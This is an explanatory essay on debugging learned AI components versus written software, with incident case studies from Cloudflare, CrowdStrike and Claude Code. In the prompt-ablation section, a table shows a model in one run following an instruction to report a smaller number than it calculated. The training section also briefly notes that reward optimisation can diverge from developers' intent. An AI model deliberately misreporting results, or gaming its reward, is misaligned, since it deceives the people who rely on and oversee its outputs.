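# Why failures of learned AI components are harder to investigate than failures of written software

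## What is a learned component, and how does it differ from a written program?

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are fitted to data. In a written program, people specify the behaviour as instructions or rules. Most products sold as "AI" combine the two. A spam filter, an obstacle detector on a driverless train and a chatbot each contain at least one learned component, surrounded by ordinary code that feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. A small component may have a handful of weights, while a large language model, the kind of component behind a chatbot, can have many billions.

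The difference between a learned component and a written program matters most when something goes wrong. When written software fails, engineers can usually find the line, setting or interaction that caused the failure, test that explanation by experiment, and write a lasting fix. The same steps are less reliable when the behaviour came from training. The reasons lie in how writing a program differs from training a component.

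### Programs that people write

Suppose a company wants to keep fraudulent invoices out of its inbox. It decides to block any email that has an attachment and comes from a sender not on its list of suppliers.

A programmer can write a mail filter as step-by-step code. The program opens the email, counts the attachments, and lets the email through if there are none. Otherwise it compares the sender's address with each entry on the supplier list in turn and blocks the email if none match. Programmers call this style imperative. The order of the steps is part of the program, and an engineer can follow them one at a time to find out why the filter blocked an email.

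The programmer can also write only the condition: block a mail if it has an attachment and its sender is not on the supplier list. A separate piece of software, the engine, then works out how to check it. A program written this way is called declarative. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a query describes the records someone wants, and the database engine chooses how to search for them. Leroy (2024), in *Declarative programming*, a lecture at the Collège de France, characterizes the approach as describing what to compute much more than each step of the computation. He traces it from LISP and APL in the 1960s to Prolog, a language of logical rules, in the 1970s. In such languages, the programmer does not manage memory or the order of operations.

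People also use "declarative" loosely, for both logic and functional programming, or for any logic that somebody has written down. Lampson (2010), in *Declarative Programming*, wrote that he did not really know what declarative programming was, and that the term seemed to be an umbrella for "the kind of programming we wish we had". He excluded programs that give the computer a long sequence of small steps, such as ordinary code with loops. He also excluded systems that guess what their users meant, because a declarative program is as precise as any other.

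The blog post *What Declarative Languages Are* (2013) applies a stricter test. It counts a language as declarative if the mathematical account of its programs' meaning contains nontrivial existential quantifiers, which are claims of the form "there exists something such that...". Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, pass this test. A pattern matches a text if there exists a way to divide the text so that each part of the pattern fits a piece, and the engine searches for that division. SQL, Prolog and CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages, also pass. Lampson's account and this one are compatible on the point that matters for investigating failures, which is that the author of a declarative program states exactly what must hold, or what result is wanted, and an engine supplies the steps.

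Some of a program's behaviour may depend on configuration, the settings outside the code that the program reads when it runs. The supplier list is configuration, so adding a name to it changes which mails the filter blocks without changing the code. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter from the company's workbook for the engineers who keep its services running, loosely defines configuration as a human-computer interface for modifying system behaviour. The chapter divides a system into software, data and configuration, but describes the borders between them as often unclear. For example, some programs accept configuration written in a full programming language, and some databases contain stored procedures that amount to complex applications.

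Configuration can itself be declarative. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, an engineer writes down the desired state of the cluster but not the steps for reaching it. Controllers, which are loops that run without end, watch the cluster's current state and make changes that bring it closer to the desired one. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which switches equipment on or off to bring a room towards the temperature someone has set.

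In each of these forms, a person wrote the text that determines what the program does. The text may contain mistakes or have effects its author didn't expect, but it contains a rule that people can read.

### The same filter, learned

The company could train a filter instead. The trained filter checks each email for four features, starts with a fixed base score, and adds the weight of each feature it finds.

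| Term in the sum | Weight |
|---|---|
| Base, added for every mail | −2.8 |
| The word "invoice" | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar sender | 1.5 |
| Attachment | 1.0 |
| Sent at night | 0.8 |

The filter blocks the mail when the sum is above 0. Now take a genuine invoice from a new supplier, sent late in the evening with the bill attached. It has all four features:

−2.8 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.7

A standard formula, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns a sum *s* into a probability of fraud *p*. A sum of 0 gives one half, so blocking sums above 0 means blocking whenever the filter rates fraud as more likely than not. A sum of 1.7 gives about 0.85, so the filter blocks a bill that the company owes.

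This model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned component. The weight of 1.2 for the word "invoice" came from training, and nobody at the company chose it.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts with examples, which for the mail filter are old emails that staff have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on whether such methods can be used in aircraft, cars and medical devices, describes this as supervised learning. Each input comes with a known output, and the aim is to find a mapping from inputs to outputs that also works on new inputs.

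The weights begin at more or less arbitrary values, so the first outputs are useless. A loss function gives each output a number, which is higher for worse outputs. For a filter, engineers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

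The training algorithm then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and the step size is a small number that the engineers pick. The algorithm repeats this adjustment over the examples, often many times, until the loss stops falling or the engineers stop it. The engineers choose the examples, the features, the loss function and the step size, but the algorithm sets the weights.

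Larger components work by the same procedure. A neural network arranges its sums in layers, with each layer's results becoming the next layer's inputs, and training adjusts millions or billions of weights. People chose and named the mail filter's four features, but a network also forms intermediate features during training, and these have no names. According to the National Academies committee, training rarely finds weights that bring the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training examples would guarantee nothing about new inputs. Statistical guarantees exist, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

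Developers train a language model in stages, with different data and different measures of success. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word or a fragment of one. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Since the next token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can use text on the scale of the internet. After pretraining, the model can continue a passage plausibly, but it may well follow a question with more questions.

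In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with the kind of replies they want and train the model further on those pairs. This stage uses the same loss as before, but far fewer examples, which are more carefully chosen.

In reinforcement learning, the language model produces its own replies instead of copying examples. A reward signal scores the replies, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict their ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In the committee's general description, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, and the result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. Training raises the score, which may not match what the developers had in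 mind.

Each of these stages changes the same set of weights.

### Specification and opacity

An engineer can check the written mail filter against its specification, which is the company's stated intention to block attachments from senders who are not suppliers. Any departure from that specification is a bug. For the learned filter, the engineer has only the labelled mails and a general wish to stop fraud. *Safety*, a chapter from a textbook on building products with machine learning, states that learned models have no meaningful functional specification and that developers may be unable to say what correctness would mean. The National Academies committee, considering engineering standards, similarly found that established techniques for validating safety software are generally incompatible with machine learning, which is not "specification driven".

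The committee also compares error rates. On ImageNet, a test in which a model names the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent. Standards for critical subsystems set a target failure rate below one in a billion. Although the two figures measure slightly different things, they show that wrong outputs from a learned component are normal and that the rest of the system has to allow for them.

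*Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the textbook, therefore advises designers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to build protection around it, much of it in written rules. A list of banned words can screen the replies that an email program suggests. On a driverless train, pressure sensors in the doors protect passengers even when the camera model fails to detect them. Investigators of many AI product failures therefore have to examine both learned and written parts. Most trained models are deterministic in use, so even an unreliable one repeats the same mistake on the same input. Randomness is more common during training, where two runs on identical data can produce different weights.

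A learned component is also opaque, meaning that even someone who can inspect it cannot read off the reasons for its outputs. Opacity differs from secrecy. A bank may keep its payment software secret, but its own engineers can open the code and read the rules. Some developers of language models publish the weights, which are all the numbers a model uses to produce its replies. Anyone who downloads them can read and change the numbers and run the model, but will not find a passage that explains why it gave a particular answer.

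The mail filter is only partly opaque. Its weights show that the word "invoice" added 1.2 to the sum, but not why the figure is 1.2. Perhaps fraudsters favoured the word in the years the training mails came from, or staff labelled some of those mails carelessly. In a large network, even reading what a weight contributes mostly fails to explain the output, because a single weight rarely corresponds to anything with a name. The National Academies committee judged that engineers cannot find gaps and errors in such a network by inspecting its internals, though it noted that researchers are looking for ways to extract causal explanations from the weights.

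### The vocabulary of incidents

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or failed its users badly enough to call for a response. Definitions written for AI tend to focus on harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, and uses "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects. Software operators count more events as incidents, since an hour-long outage may injure nobody and still need explaining. One blocked invoice would hardly count under any of these definitions, but a month of blocked invoices, after which suppliers stop delivering, would be an incident for the company at least.

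Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took to limit or resolve it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat.

"Root cause" has a stricter and a looser sense. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems* defines it strictly, as a defect in a software or human system whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. Too little automation, a program that crashed on bad input and a poorly tested script may each be a root cause of the same incident, and each needs repair. *Safety* uses the term more loosely, for any basic event that causes or contributes to a hazard. In its example, a delivery robot drives too fast without recognising pedestrians, and the possible causes include a bug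 in the speed controller, faulty brakes and a wrong prediction by the pedestrian detector. The stricter definition is more useful for judging an investigation, because the looser one lets an investigator write down "wrong prediction" and stop without finding anything to repair. In the stricter sense, a root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened and whose removal should prevent a repeat.

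Investigators check the first half of that definition with a counterfactual test. They change one suspected cause, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the failure disappears. Suppose the written mail filter has blocked a genuine invoice because someone forgot to enter a new supplier on the list. An engineer adds the name and sends the same mail through the same code, and it arrives. Removing the attachment would also have let the mail through, so the attachment was a necessary condition of the failure too. But suppliers need to attach their bills, so the company would want to repair only the missing name.

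## How is a failure in ordinary software investigated?

A counterfactual test needs a suspected cause, and finding one takes up most of an investigation. The cause of the blocked invoice was easy to find because the filter is a very small program that reads a single list. A large online service has far more places to look. Engineers usually detect the failure, restore the service, build a timeline, reproduce the failure, localise it, test the suspected cause, fix it, add a test that would catch its return, and assign the follow-up work, in roughly that order. The steps overlap, and a team goes back to an earlier one whenever a hypothesis fails.

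### Detection, restoration and the timeline

Engineers learn of failures from complaints or from monitoring software, which tracks figures such as the share of requests that end in an error and raises an alert when one crosses a threshold. For the mail filter, the first sign might be a call from a supplier about an unpaid bill. Google treats a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the incident, as a reason to write a postmortem.

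Engineers usually restore the service before explaining the failure. Often the quickest way is a rollback to the last version that worked. In one case that Google describes, a release took down a critical service despite thorough testing, but the outage lasted only four minutes because the engineer rolled it back at once. A rollback also provides evidence, because if the service recovers, the fault probably involves something that differs between the two versions. But it can destroy evidence too, since restarting a program wipes its memory. If the delay is acceptable, engineers save the logs and a copy of the failing state first.

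Larger incidents need coordination. *Site Reliability Engineering*, the Google book that contains the postmortem chapter, lists separate roles, a recognised command post, a live document on the state of the incident, and clear handoffs among the elements of incident management. The live document later helps the team write the timeline, which records what changed, how the systems behaved and what people did, and when. A cause has to come before its effect, so the timeline rules out any change deployed after the first error. Engineers would naturally suspect a change made a few minutes before the first error, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the change caused it.

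### Reproducing and localising the failure

Reproducing a failure means making it happen on demand. An engineer could try to reproduce the mail filter's failure by sending the blocked invoice through a copy of the program. Until a failure can be reproduced, nobody can tell whether a repair worked or the failure just happened not to occur that time. A University of Washington lecture on debugging therefore recommends reproducing the failure, with as small a test as possible, before searching for the faulty code.

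The search for the cause resembles experimental science. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller describes a loop in which the engineer forms a hypothesis, derives a prediction from it, runs an experiment to test the prediction, and then refines or replaces the hypothesis. He calls a theory a "diagnosis" only if it both explains the earlier observations, including the failure, and predicts future ones, such as that the failure will no longer appear after the fix.

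If the program crashed, the first clue is usually a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at the time, typically with the file and line number of each. If the mail filter crashed on a mail with no sender address, the trace would show the line that tried to read the address and the function call that led to it. A trace shows where the program stopped, but the mistake may be in other code that stored a bad value hours earlier. A program that gives a wrong answer without crashing, like the filter that blocks a genuine invoice, leaves no stack trace.

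When something used to work, engineers can search the history instead. Version control systems such as Git store every change to a program's text, so anyone can rebuild an old version. In a bisection, the engineer names one version that worked and a later one that fails. Git picks a version halfway between, and the engineer tests it. If it works, the change that broke the program came later; if it fails, the change is that version or an earlier one. Either way half of the candidates drop out, and the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes:

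tests ≈ log₂(changes)

Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a search through 1,000 changes needs about 10 tests, and a search through a million needs about 20. In an example from Git's manual, the program reports 675 revisions left to test and estimates roughly 10 steps.

Bisection depends on a reliable test. If the failure occurs only sometimes, a faulty version can pass by chance and send the search into the wrong half of the history. The program must also have gone from working to failing only once in the period searched, and the versions in between must run.

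### Delta debugging

Bisection needs an ordered history and looks for a single change. Delta debugging, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed, works on any set of circumstances that together produce a failure, such as the lines of an input file, a user's actions or unordered code changes. It removes as many of them as it can while still reproducing the failure.

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) gives the algorithm. It cuts the set in two and tests each half separately. If one half still produces the failure, the algorithm discards the other and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the set into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then the set without that piece. Whenever a smaller set still fails, the search continues with that one. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

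Zeller and Hildebrandt call such a result 1-minimal. A smaller failing set may still exist, because removing two elements together could preserve the failure even if removing either one alone makes it disappear. But finding the smallest set for certain would require testing every subset, and a set of *n* elements has 2ⁿ subsets.

*Automated Debugging* (Zeller, 2001) describes a test of the method on Mozilla, a web browser that crashed when a user printed a certain page. In 57 automated runs, the method cut the page from 896 lines of HTML to one line, and another 25 runs cut that line to a single tag that creates a selection menu. A separate search found that only 3 of the user's 95 recorded actions mattered. The original bug report had mentioned print margins and printing to a file, which were both unrelated to the crash.

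Zeller also used the method on code changes. After an upgrade of GDB, a program for examining other programs as they run, a graphical front end called DDD no longer passed on command-line arguments correctly. The two versions of GDB differed by 178,000 lines, which Zeller's group split into 8,721 separate changes. Each test applied some of those changes, rebuilt GDB and checked for the failure. Some combinations wouldn't build, so the algorithm needed a third outcome, "unresolved", alongside pass and fail. After 97 tests, which took about six and a half hours, one changed line remained. It altered the word "arguments" in a message to "argument list", and DDD, which read that message to find the arguments, could no longer parse it.

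The new wording was good English, and neither program was clearly at fault. Zeller's group first reversed the change in GDB and later upgraded DDD to handle the new text. Delta debugging had isolated the difference that produced the failure, but people still had to decide, as Zeller puts it, where to break the chain of causes.

### Algorithmic debugging for declarative programs

Declarative programs need a different approach, because the programmer states a condition and an engine chooses the steps. Watching those steps one by one would mostly teach an engineer how the engine works. Ehud Shapiro proposed a method called algorithmic debugging, which involves asking about results instead. He presented it in his 1982 Yale thesis, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983).

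The debugger first repeats the computation that went wrong and records it as a tree, with the final answer at the top and, below each result, the results it was computed from. Each result carries a reference to the rule or data that produced it. For a program made of logical rules, the tree is also the program's proof of its answer. The debugger then has someone, usually the programmer, check whether particular results are correct, to find a wrong result whose inputs are all correct. When it finds one, the fault must be in the rule or data that produced that result.

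Take the written mail filter again. It has two rules. The first is to block a mail if it has an attachment and its sender is not a supplier. The second is that a sender is a supplier if the supplier table has a row with the sender's address. The filter has just blocked an invoice from a paper merchant that has supplied the company for years. The tree looks like this:

- The filter blocks the mail. *Wrong.*
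  - The mail has an attachment. *Right.*
  - The sender is not a supplier. *Wrong.*
    - The supplier table has no row for this sender. *Wrong.*

The engineer already knows that the top result is wrong, so the debugger asks about the two results below it. One, that the mail has an attachment, is correct. The other is wrong because the merchant is a supplier, so the debugger moves down that branch and asks whether the table should lack a row for this address. It should not, and nothing lies below that result, so the search stops there. The rules are sound, but the table is missing a row.

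Suppose instead that the row was in place, but a programmer had typed "or" for "and" in the first rule. The filter would block every mail with an attachment, including the merchant's. Both inputs to the top result would be right, because the mail has an attachment and the filter recognises the sender as a supplier. The search would therefore stop at the top result and locate the fault in the first rule. The same questions can thus be used to distinguish a faulty rule from faulty data.

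The search always finds a fault because each step moves from a wrong result to a wrong result below it. The tree is finite, so the debugger eventually reaches a wrong result with no wrong inputs. It can ask fewer questions by starting in the middle. Shapiro's "divide and query" strategy picks a result that splits the remaining tree roughly in half, much as bisection splits a version history.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of symptom in logic programs, a wrong answer and a missing answer. Negation can turn one into the other. In the mail filter, the missing row is a missing answer, but it leads to a wrong decision to block because the first rule contains the word "not".

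The method depends on every intermediate result having a known meaning. Caballero and colleagues define the "intended interpretation" of a program as the set of all possible computations with their expected results. The person answering does not have to write out that set, but must be able to judge any result the debugger shows. For example, somebody in accounts knows whether this merchant is a supplier. In a large learned component, however, nobody could say what most of the intermediate numbers should be.

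Even for written programs, the condition can be hard to meet in practice. Caballero and colleagues mention a debugger that, when used on a compiler, asked a question more than 1,400 lines long. Trees for real programs can take up gigabytes. Databases add another difficulty because the person answering may need to see the data as it was when the program read it. If a colleague had restored the merchant's row before the investigation began, repeating the computation would have revealed nothing wrong. Researchers have extended the method to SQL, Haskell and Java, but the survey concludes that it had not yet moved from universities into industry. Engineers commonly do something similar by hand, printing intermediate results and looking for the first wrong one.

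### Fixes, regression tests and blameless postmortems

Putting the merchant's row back repairs the immediate fault. Engineers also add a regression test, an automated check that reproduces the old failure and runs on later versions. The University of Washington lecture lists this step before the fix, which lets the engineer see the test fail before the repair and pass after it. For the mail filter, a good test might send a sample invoice from every supplier in the company's accounts and check that all of them arrive. This would catch a missing row for any supplier, including those who have not complained yet.

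An engineer still has to find out why the row disappeared. The table's history might show that an employee deleted it while clearing out old entries. In many workplaces, the investigation would end once that employee was identified. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, instead write "blameless postmortems", which identify the contributing causes without accusing any person or team. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted properly given the information they had.

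The policy helps investigators get the accounts they need, because according to Google, people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. It also changes which explanations investigators accept. "The table editor deletes active suppliers without a warning" points to a repair, whereas "an employee deleted the row" leads to little more than telling the employee to be careful. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal.

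Google's teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are downtime beyond a set threshold, any loss of data, an emergency intervention such as a rollback, and a slow recovery. Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team collected the key data, whether the root-cause analysis goes deep enough, and whether the repairs have the right priority. The team then shares the finished document with a wider group and adds it to a collection of past incidents. Google maintains that a blameless culture makes its systems more reliable, and the earlier book says postmortems have led to fewer outages. Both claims rest on the company's own experience, and neither chapter gives figures to support them.

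### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of the network stopped working, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed postmortem the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019. A learned component was close to the failure, but the faults were all in written software.

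| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy a change to database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem; engineers start investigating a minute later |
| 11:35 | The team opens an incident call |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers concentrate on Workers KV, a storage service that seems to be degraded |
| 13:05 | They route Workers KV and a login service around the failing software, which reduces the impact |
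| 13:37 | The team is confident that a bot-detection file is the trigger and works on restoring an older version |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation of new files and confirm that the old one works |
| 14:30 | The correct file is in place worldwide and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Elsewhere in the same postmortem, Cloudflare gives the start time as 11:20. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, dates the start of the failures to about 11:30 and describes them as server errors rather than network faults.

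Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model's inputs, called features, are listed in a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes so that the company can react to new kinds of bot. The query retrieved the columns of a certain table but did not specify which database the table was in. This caused no harm while the query's account had access to only one database. The permissions change at 11:05 made the tables of a second, underlying database visible as well, so the query began to return duplicates.

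The program that routes traffic had a fixed limit of 200 features because it sets memory aside in advance. The model normally used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200, so the check on the limit returned an error. The code that received the error had no instructions for handling it and used a command in the programming language Rust that extracts a successful result or, if there is none, halts the thread. The thread halted, and visitors got an error page. Cloudflare says in its summary that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, since twice 60 is only 120. It later says that the rows "more than" doubled, but doesn't give the final number.

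Customers on an older version of the routing program saw no such errors. But that version gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules to block bots turned away many genuine visitors.

The team at first suspected an attack because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare was applying the permissions change gradually across its database machines, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated machine and a good one otherwise. The network failed or recovered depending on the latest file. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down at about the same time. This was a coincidence, but to some of the engineers it looked like an attack on both systems. Cloudflare had also seen a recent series of very large attacks, and engineers worried in the internal chat that this was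 another.

In hindsight, the fluctuation that misled the engineers was close to a counterfactual test, because the same software, handling much the same traffic, failed or recovered depending on which file it had received. The engineers deliberately ran such a test at 14:24 by loading the older file, and they saw the system recover. They then distributed that file and restarted the routing program. Cloudflare afterwards committed to checking its own configuration files as strictly as user input, adding more switches for turning features off across the network, stopping error reports from overloading its machines, and reviewing how every module of the routing program handles errors.

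The model's weights played no part in the failure. Cloudflare could publish the faulty query and identify the missing condition because people had written the code involved at each step.

### Do complex failures have a root cause?

Some accident specialists object to the phrase "root cause". Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe requires several small failures at once, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook concludes that naming a root cause after an accident is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific.

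He also warns that people who know the outcome tend to think the warning signs should have been obvious. Anyone reading Cloudflare's timeline will notice the permissions change at 11:05, right before the first errors, but at 11:32 the engineers saw a storage service in trouble and a network that kept recovering by itself.

John Allspaw brought the argument to web services in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. He calls it a myth that a single event sets off the chain leading to an outage. His later post *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) criticises a popular technique in which investigators ask "why?" about a failure, then "why?" about each answer, roughly five times in all. Each answer leads to one further question, so the technique tends to produce a single chain of causes even when several chains combined to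 cause the failure.

Allspaw credits much of that criticism to others, among them Nancy Leveson, an expert on accident prevention who objects to models that treat an accident as a row of falling dominoes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from American railways in the late nineteenth century. In one seven-year period, about 16,000 workers died while coupling trains and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries. Managers blamed the workers' errors. Then the government outlawed coupling by hand, and the death rate fell.

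These objections are convincing against the idea that each failure has exactly one cause, but much weaker against a search for several causes. Google's definition of a postmortem already allows for more than one root cause. Its example postmortem, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces in a talk, describes a 66-minute outage of an imaginary Shakespeare search service. Under "Root Causes" it lists both an exceptionally high load and a resource leak, a fault in which a program fails to release something it has finished using.

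By the strict definition of a root cause, the Cloudflare outage had at least four. Without the permissions change, the query would have kept returning about 60 features. If the query had named its database, the new permissions would have made no difference. If the limit had been higher, the file would have loaded, although duplicate features might have distorted the bot scores. And if the code had handled the error by keeping the previous file, visitors would probably have noticed nothing. Cloudflare reported testing only the file itself, but each of the four is a definite claim about written text, so an engineer with a copy of the system could check it by changing that text and running the program again. The railway example also fits this pattern, since the government removed a condition that somebody could state, and the deaths fell.

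Cook also argues that an identical accident is very unlikely, because the hidden faults in a complex system keep changing, and that fixes aimed at the last link in the chain do little for safety. Written software is a partial exception. Under the same conditions, Cloudflare's query would have produced the same bad file every five minutes until someone intervened, so even a narrow fix was worth making. But a narrow fix does not protect against different failures. ThousandEyes' *Internet Report* (2025) notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later.

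Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) go further than Cook in *The Complexity of Failure*. They treat failure as an emergent property, which belongs to the whole system and not to any of its parts, and they question whether an investigation can produce the "true story" of an accident. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for the software in the Cloudflare case, because engineers can rerun the program with one part changed. It is more persuasive for the people involved, because nobody can repeat that morning to learn whether the team would have found the bad file sooner if the status page had stayed up or if there had been no recent attacks to remember.

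## What changes when configuration or a prompt sets the behaviour?

A configuration file brought down much of Cloudflare's network in November 2025. A chatbot's system prompt, the standing natural-language instructions that the model receives before the user's input, is similar to configuration. Engineers keep both kinds of text in version control, compare versions line by line (a "diff"), and revert changes that cause trouble.

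An engineer can work out the effect of changing a configuration setting by reading the code that uses it. To find the effect of changing a sentence in a prompt, the engineer has to run the model many times and measure the results, because no code specifies how the model responds to that sentence.

### Outages that begin with a configuration change

Configuration changes triggered 31 per cent of the outages in a sample of thousands of Google's postmortems from 2010 to 2017, according to the company's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*. New versions of programs triggered 37 per cent, and the third most common trigger, a change in users' behaviour, accounted for only 9 per cent. Google records triggers separately from root causes because the event that starts an outage may only expose an older fault. The largest root-cause category was software, at about 41 per cent.

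More recent figures support this but are incomplete. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the most common cause in failure reports from Azure and Google Cloud, but the ranking excludes the nearly 46 per cent of outages that had no stated cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) attributes 24.5 per cent of incidents to configuration. More than half of those came from plain mistakes, such as starting far fewer copies of a model than the service needed.

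Some companies therefore test configuration as strictly as code. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check that every code and configuration change at Meta must pass. A change goes to a few machines first, and the system compares their error rate and other metrics with those of machines that don't have the change yet. If the changed machines do worse, most of Meta's deployment systems roll the change back. This amounts to a counterfactual test on live traffic, but it only catches failures that affect the chosen metrics.

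### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals, according to KL and colleagues. CrowdStrike published its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) less than three weeks later.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can halt the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for, so that it can keep up with new attacks without changes to its code. The company classifies these files as configuration data, separate from the code and machine learning models in Falcon.

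In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The missing value caused no failure at first, because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's test files had the same wildcard. On 19 July a new file required a specific match in the 21st field, so Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values and crashed Windows. A separate program had checked and approved the file, because it was also written for 21 inputs.

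CrowdStrike's investigators confirmed this from a crash dump, a copy of the computer's memory from the moment of the crash. They found the exact instruction that failed, which was fetching the 21st item. The list held 20 valid items, followed by a value that didn't point to valid memory.

The new file triggered the outage, but the mismatch had been in the written software since February. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also changed its build tools to check the number of inputs whenever they compile the program, and used this new check to confirm that no other pattern type had the same fault. The explanation was precise enough for CrowdStrike to rule out failures that had not happened yet. CrowdStrike says this scenario can't recur, and the claim is credible because the check on the list's length blocks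 the faulty read whatever a file contains.

### How engineers measure the effect of a prompt

A language model receives its system prompt and the user's request as one sequence of tokens. The weights determine how each sentence changes the probabilities of the next token, and many products then choose that token partly at random. The same instruction can therefore have different effects across models, across requests, or across repeated runs of the same request.

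Engineers usually measure the effect of a prompt line by ablation, which means removing the line, rerunning the same requests and comparing the results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model had to calculate how long some workers would need to finish a puzzle. The researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each version five times.

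| Part removed | Answers in five runs | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | – |
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| Requirement to convert the units of the answer | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.0 |
| Instruction to report a smaller number than calculated | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0 |

Without the puzzle's size and the working speeds, the model had nothing to calculate and fell back on small numbers. Most of these happened to match its earlier answer, so the last column alone makes those details look almost irrelevant. The effect of a line can also depend on which other lines are present. The instruction to report a smaller number seems to have no effect, but when the researchers removed the unit conversion, the model followed that instruction in one of the five answers and gave 30 instead of 60.

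Lines in a prompt can also duplicate each other. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gave a model a long description of a person's behaviour and replaced single sentences that seemed important with neutral filler. It found no effect, possibly because other sentences conveyed the same pattern. It also attributed some of the variation to rerunning the model rather than to the missing sentence.

Rare failures take many more runs to detect. If a line causes an offensive reply to 1 request in 100, five runs will miss it about 95 per cent of the time, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. An engineer would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Delta debugging a prompt would therefore require hundreds of runs for each test.

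### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used ablation in one of the most detailed public investigations of an AI product. The product was Claude Code, a program in which a Claude model reads and edits a user's code. In spring 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

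| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Answers that users found less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Lower coding quality |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's evaluations had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. It later called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff". The evaluations may well have been accurate, but Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted.

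An ordinary programming mistake deleted the reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later turns. Anthropic wanted to delete the older parts once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the code deleted them on every turn from then on. The model went on editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier edits.

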